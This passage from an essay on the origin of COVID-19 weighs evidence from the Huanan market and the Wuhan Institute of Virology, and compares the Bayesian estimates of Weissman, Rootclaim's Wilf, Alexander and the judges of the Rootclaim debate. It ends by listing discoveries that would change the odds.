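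The messages are weak evidence about the origin, because they were first reactions to data that everybody can now examine. They are better evidence that experts still considered the question open a few weeks before the paper seemed to close it. Four of the five still defend spillover. Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues used the label again in the title of a 2025 article, *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic*.

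In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed the virus was man-made. It stopped on 26 May, the day President Biden announced that he had ordered intelligence agencies to report on the virus's origin within 90 days. No decisive evidence had appeared in between. Facebook's rule did not cover claims that a natural virus had escaped in a lab accident, but users who saw posts about "the lab" disappear could hardly be expected to know that.

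### Evidence from the market

In the debate Alexander describes, Peter Miller, who argued for spillover, relied mainly on evidence from the Huanan Seafood Market. The first officially confirmed patient sold goods there, as did the next four, and about half of the first 40 had some link to it. Traders also sold live raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. Chinese officials denied these sales until a 2014 photograph showed otherwise. Positive samples were concentrated in the corner of the market where traders sold most of the wildlife.

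A cluster of cases at the market doesn't prove that the virus first infected people there, because an infected visitor could have brought it in. An advisory group of independent scientists concluded in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) that the market played a significant role in early spread but may not have been the starting point. Half of the early patients had no known link to the market. Miller replied that most infections are too mild for doctors to notice, so many links would have gone unrecorded.

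The virus had two early strains, Lineage A and Lineage B. Lineage A is genetically closer to the related bat viruses, but every market patient whose strain is known had Lineage B, which suggests that the virus had already been spreading elsewhere. Miller answered that two infected animals had each passed a different strain to people, and that Lineage A was also found in one sample from the market and in a neighbourhood next to it. Weissman says that a well-known paper supporting two spillovers contained errors, and that correcting them reverses its conclusion.

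Nobody has found an infected animal. All 457 animal samples from the market were negative, as were more than 80,000 from wild and farmed animals across China. By contrast, researchers found the animals that probably passed on the viruses behind the 2002 SARS and 2012 MERS outbreaks.

How much this counts against spillover depends on whether the searches could have succeeded. Officials closed the market on 1 January 2020, and the raccoon dogs seem to have been gone before anybody tested them. Many of the 80,000 samples were collected years before the outbreak. WHO's advisory group says investigators still haven't properly traced the farms and traders that supplied the market. The missing animal is therefore evidence against spillover, but weaker evidence than you might assume from the number of samples.

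The virologist Jesse Bloom checked which animals' genetic material appeared alongside the virus in the market swabs. Raccoon dogs ranked near the bottom, and largemouth bass, which can't catch the virus, ranked first. Wilf, the other debater, took this as evidence against an infected raccoon dog. Miller replied that a method that ranks a fish first can't identify the source. Infected people had probably spread the virus around the market before anyone took swabs, so the result is weak evidence either way.

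### Evidence from the laboratory and the genome

The Wuhan Institute of Virology was one of the world's main centres for research on bat coronaviruses. In 2018 it joined the EcoHealth Alliance and two universities in a proposal called DEFUSE, which asked an American defence agency to fund experiments on sarbecoviruses, the group that includes the SARS virus. The researchers planned to combine parts of related viruses and test the results in human cells and in mice with a human-like receptor. Drafts also discussed adding a furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the spike protein. A human enzyme can cut the protein there, which helps a virus infect the airways.

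The agency turned the proposal down. But SARS-CoV-2, which appeared in Wuhan less than two years later, has a furin cleavage site created by an insertion of 12 genetic letters. No other known sarbecovirus has such a site. Weissman adds that the institute received a Chinese grant on a similar topic, and that the DEFUSE partners discussed doing work in Wuhan at a lower safety level to save money.

Miller replied that the proposal assigned the genetic engineering to the University of North Carolina, not to Wuhan. He said that RaTG13, the closest relative the institute was known to have, differs too much from SARS-CoV-2 to be its starting point. He added that the institute regularly published lists of its viruses, the last in mid-2019, and that none included a closer match. Yuri Deigin, who argued the genetics for the other side, answered that researchers often have a backlog of unpublished samples.

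The site is also odd for a laboratory product. Engineers had a standard design that worked well, and this one was different and looked less effective in theory. Similar insertions occur in nature, including a 15-letter one in a coronavirus called HKU1. Deigin replied that scientists who wanted to learn how natural pandemics begin might have chosen a natural-looking site. That is possible, but it adds an assumption to the laboratory hypothesis and so lowers its prior probability.

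The two sides also disagree about how quickly the virus adapted. A virus that enters a new species often goes through a burst of mutations that help it adapt, and SARS-CoV-2 showed little sign of one in people. Weissman thinks this suggests the virus had already grown in human cells or humanised mice. Miller told the judges that the virus had shown no such burst in mink or deer either, so its absence in people was not evidence either way. Weissman cites studies that did find faster evolution in both animals, and specialists could settle this dispute without help from China.

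### The $100,000 debate

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that applies Bayes' rule to public controversies. It concluded that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on that conclusion against anyone willing to debate it. Miller, a programmer with no particular standing in the field, accepted, although the stake was a large part of his savings.

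They agreed on two judges with relevant training, the microbiologist Will van Treuren and the mathematician Eric Stansifer. Each judge received $5,000 and spent about 100 hours on the case. The debate took place over three sessions and produced 15 hours of video. In 2024 both judges decided for spillover. Alexander, who received $1,000 for holding the stakes, raised his probability of spillover from about 50% to 90%.

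The verdict is worth taking seriously because both sides had accepted the judges and could answer each other at length. But a good memory and thorough preparation also help a debater win. Wilf himself said that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world, and afterwards asked for future debates to be in writing. Miller was an exceptionally good advocate, and a better-prepared opponent might have raised points that the judges never heard.

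Both judges also wrote out a Bayesian calculation, though neither relied on it much. Stansifer doubted that the method was appropriate, and van Treuren said that such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity".

### Weissman's calculation

Weissman, a physicist at the University of Illinois, posted his paper in October 2026 and revised it in November. He compares spillover of any kind with one alternative, an accident in research along the lines of DEFUSE. Leaving out other kinds of accident can only lower his odds for a research origin, and he thinks it lowers them very little.

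His prior for spillover is 1 in 20 per year, because there had been one known outbreak of a new sarbecovirus in people in about 20 years. For an accident, he multiplies three guesses: an 80% chance that the research went ahead, a 10% chance that it produced a virus able to spread rapidly, and a 10% chance per year that such a virus escaped. These come to 1 in 125; he writes 1 in 140, but the difference is too small to matter. He then multiplies the prior odds by five likelihood ratios.

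| Evidence | Chance if research | Chance if spillover | Likelihood ratio | Odds for research so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior: a new sarbecovirus in 2019 | 1/140 | 1/20 | – | 1 to 7 |
| The outbreak began in Wuhan | 0.8 | 0.01 | 80 | 11 to 1 |
| Nobody has found an animal host | 1 | 2/7 | 3.5 | 40 to 1 |
| Little early adaptation in people | – | – | 3 | 120 to 1 |
| A recently inserted furin cleavage site | 1/2 | 1/6 | 3 | 360 to 1 |
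| The pattern of cutting sites | – | – | 3 | 1,080 to 1 |

Some of these ratios are more cautious than the ones supporters of a leak usually give. For the furin cleavage site, Weissman notes that SARS-like viruses had spread in four other kinds of mammal without acquiring one. A standard formula for small samples gives a chance of (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 1 in 6, that the next virus to spread this way would have one. Many people put the chance in nature far lower, but they forget that a virus without the site might never have caused a pandemic to explain.

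The last row concerns the places where certain laboratory enzymes cut genetic material. Drafts of DEFUSE described building a virus from six segments, and the cutting sites in SARS-CoV-2 would divide it into six conveniently sized pieces. About 0.3% of related viruses have such a pattern. But a critic, Zach Hensel, showed that the relevant parts of the genome match natural relatives, so the pattern could have come from them. Given those relatives, simulations produced the pattern by chance about 20% of the time. Weissman assumes a 50% chance that a laboratory would have altered a genome that nearly had the pattern. This raises the probability of the pattern from 20% to 60% if the virus came from a laboratory, which gives a ratio of 3.

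Finally, Weissman allows for uncertainty about the prior by averaging over a wide range of values. For example, if the odds for research were equally likely to be 110 to 1 or 11,000 to 1, the probabilities would be 99.1% and 99.99%. Their average is about 99.5%, or odds of 220 to 1, which is much nearer the lower figure. His fuller calculation starts with odds of 1,100 to 1 and lowers them to about 85 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%.

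### Where the calculations part

The next table compares Weissman's figures with Wilf's, Alexander's and the judges'. Alexander converted the other four calculations to a common format and warns that he may have made mistakes. The table groups his entries and shows the product of each group. Numbers above 1 favour a laboratory origin, and those below 1 favour spillover.

| Input | Weissman | Wilf | Alexander | van Treuren | Stansifer |
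|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds, including Wuhan and whether the institute could have made the virus | 11 | 16 | 2.6 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Early cases and samples at the market | not used | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| No infected animal or wildlife trader found | 3.5 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Features of the virus and its early strains | 27 | 50 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 40 |
| Everything else | – | 0.33 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 |
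| **Final odds for a laboratory origin** | **1,100** | **530** | **0.06** | **0.004** | **0.0008** |
| Final odds without the market row | 1,100 | 1,070 | 59 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The table leaves out Miller's own calculation, which favoured spillover by more than a hundred billion billion to one. Alexander first called this figure partly a joke, and later said in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, on Astral Codex Ten, that Miller had never meant it seriously.

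The market row makes the largest difference. Without it, all five calculations favour a laboratory, though the judges' do so only slightly. If Weissman included van Treuren's figure of 0.001 in his calculation, his odds would fall from 1,100 to 1 to about even.

Much of the dispute depends on how likely the first visible cluster was to be at this market if the virus had escaped from a laboratory and was spreading unnoticed in Wuhan. Miller said about 1 in 10,000, because roughly that share of the city's residents worked there. He added that phone data showed 1,600 busier places in Wuhan. Wilf answered that markets are crowded, cold and badly ventilated, and that later outbreaks in Beijing, Singapore and Thailand also surfaced at markets. Weissman counts three such outbreaks among about 40 large Asian cities, which suggests a chance of about 1 in 13.

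Neither reference class is satisfactory. Miller's treats the market as a random collection of people, although some workplaces spread viruses much better than others. Weissman's includes outbreaks that may have started differently, since Miller blames the one in Beijing on imported frozen fish. It also counts any food market, although Huanan stood out because it sold the animals people would have suspected beforehand. It would be better to list outbreaks that began undetected in a large city and count how many were first detected at a market selling live wildlife, but neither side had such a list.

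Wilf's main complaint is about how sure anyone can be of a figure like 1 in 10,000. Suppose Miller's reasoning has a 90% chance of being right, and that if it is wrong the true chance is 1 in 10. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1 in 100, so a 10% doubt about the reasoning makes the evidence about a hundred times weaker. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) says he had already reduced his own figures in this way while Miller had not, so the judges were comparing cautious figures with extreme ones. Alexander accepted part of this and cut his figure for the market cases from 10,000 to 500.

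Weissman leaves out the market cluster because he thinks other evidence makes a spillover at the market about 500 times less likely than one elsewhere. With his own figures, including the cluster would hardly change his answer. But the 500 depends partly on two factors of 10 that look too large. One is for the early patients with no link to the market, but undetected mild cases could explain them. The other is for signs of earlier cases. These include several experts' recollections of hearing about the outbreak before the market cases could have started rumours of it, but people often misremember dates.

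The disputed choice of reference class for the city has a fairly small effect on the five calculations, which give Wuhan between 1% and 2.5% of natural outbreaks, roughly in line with its population. Estimates vary much more for a spillover through the wildlife trade. Miller suggested that Wuhan's role as a trading centre might justify 5 or 10%, whereas Weissman says that its share of the trade was under 0.1%. Weissman also stresses that Wuhan is more than 1,000 kilometres from the bats with the most closely related viruses, but SARS also emerged roughly that far from the bats that carry its relatives, which weakens this point.

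The estimates also differ widely on whether the institute had a virus close enough to SARS-CoV-2 to work from. Van Treuren gave this a 1% chance and Alexander 50%. Weissman has no separate entry for it, so his total leaves out the absence of any such virus from the institute's published lists, which is evidence against a leak. Alexander's figure would halve Weissman's odds of a leak to about 540 to 1, and van Treuren's would reduce them to about 11 to 1.

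Some of the evidence may also overlap. Miller listed the unusual furin cleavage site and the extra building block beside it as separate coincidences, but a scientist who made one odd choice might well make another. Weissman avoids some double counting, but three of his factors could still share a cause. If the virus had circulated for months in farmed animals that nobody tested, that would explain the missing host, and the virus might also have acquired the insertion and some useful adaptations there. In that case, the three factors together would multiply the odds by about 3.5 instead of 32, and Weissman's total would fall to about 120 to 1.

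None of these changes alone makes Weissman's result favor spillover, but together they easily could. Reasonable changes to the judges' figures could also make their result favor a leak. A final figure of 99% from either side therefore conveys much more certainty than the inputs support.

### Where institutions stand

WHO's advisory group reported in June 2025 that most of the published scientific evidence supports spillover. It found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate alteration over natural change. It could not confirm or rule out an accident, because much of the information it needed was missing, and it had no access to raw data from any source. Three members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth resigned.

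In *COVID's origins*, published in Nature, 23 of the group's 27 original members restated the conclusion. They were describing the same assessment, so the article does not count as an independent one. Holmes and his colleagues cite the group's report in support of their view, but that does not add an independent assessment either.

Other groups that studied the question also leaned towards spillover. According to Astral Codex Ten, a team of experienced forecasters put its probability at 75%, and a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from 47 countries found average probabilities of 77% for a natural origin and 21% for a research accident. Virologists know the subject best, but some also have a stake in the answer, because proof of a leak would bring tighter rules on their work. By contrast, 66% of Americans in a poll that Alexander cites believed in a leak, and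 16% believed in a natural origin.

Intelligence agencies are divided. In January 2025 the CIA, which had previously taken no side, judged a research-related origin more likely than a natural one. It made this judgment with "low confidence", a phrase agencies use when their information is thin or hard to interpret, and still considered both origins plausible. The FBI and the US Department of Energy had already leaned towards a laboratory origin, while several other agencies leaned towards a natural one. The agencies share much of their information, so each new announcement adds less evidence than it appears to.

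The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as the truth. Some of its points are fair, such as the presence of a major coronavirus laboratory in Wuhan. Others overstate the evidence. It says the virus has a feature not found in nature, presumably its furin cleavage site, but other natural coronaviruses have such sites, including the one that causes MERS. It also says the laboratory's staff fell ill in autumn 2019 with symptoms like those of COVID-19, though a 2023 US intelligence report said various diseases could have caused those symptoms.

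In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, released files that she said show Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease official when the pandemic began, influencing intelligence assessments of the origin and later denying such contacts under oath (IANS, *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments*, 2026). On 27 July, shortly before a scheduled Senate hearing, Senator Rand Paul released more than a thousand pages of Fauci's diaries (CBS News, *Fauci diaries, released by Sen. Rand Paul, touch on COVID origins*, 2026).

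Gabbard and Paul are political opponents of Fauci, so their summaries are a reason to read the documents but can't replace them. Even if Gabbard is right, the documents would mainly be evidence of what American officials did. Fauci could have tried to influence an assessment of the virus's origin regardless of whether it came from a market or a laboratory, and he might not have known which. A document from Wuhan describing the institute's experiments in 2019 would be far more informative about the origin.

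### What an open mind required, and requires

In early 2020 the possibility of a laboratory accident deserved serious investigation. The SARS virus had already escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, and in 2006 WHO thought that SARS was potentially more likely to return from a laboratory than from animals. Now a new coronavirus had appeared in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory. People could want the laboratory's records preserved and the market's animals tested without believing in either a leak or spillover.

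Scientists could have kept an open mind by saying that the genome showed no clear sign of engineering, that spillover had caused earlier outbreaks, and that they could not yet exclude a laboratory accident. Keeping an open mind did not require them to call a leak probable, and it did not justify anyone in accusing named scientists of causing the pandemic.

The evidence is better now but still incomplete. A person could defend giving spillover a probability of 80% or 40%, depending mostly on how they interpret the market cluster. A probability above about 95% for either origin is hard to defend, because it requires confidence in numbers that well-informed people estimate a thousandfold apart.

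It helps to decide beforehand which discoveries should change that estimate.

| Possible discovery | Effect |
|---|---|
| A stored animal sample from 2019 with a virus ancestral to the human strains | Would almost settle the question in favour of spillover |
| Antibodies in 2019 blood samples from wildlife farmers who supplied Wuhan | Would favour spillover, more strongly if other farmers had none |
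| A nearly identical virus in a laboratory's files from before the outbreak | Would almost settle the question in favour of an accident |
| Stored blood showing infections among institute staff before the virus was spreading in the city | Would strongly favour an accident |
| More messages between American officials | Would bear mainly on concealment |
| Another year without an infected animal | Would change little unless somebody had searched in new places |

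China controls most of the places where such evidence might be. Continuing to ask for it takes little effort, and even a small chance of an answer that helps prevent another pandemic is worth pursuing, because this one cost the world economy at least $11 trillion by the estimates that WHO's advisory group cites.

Governments can also act without waiting for the answer. Dangerous viruses have escaped from laboratories before, and have also spread from animals to people, so safer laboratories and closer monitoring of the wildlife trade would both be sensible whichever way this pandemic began.
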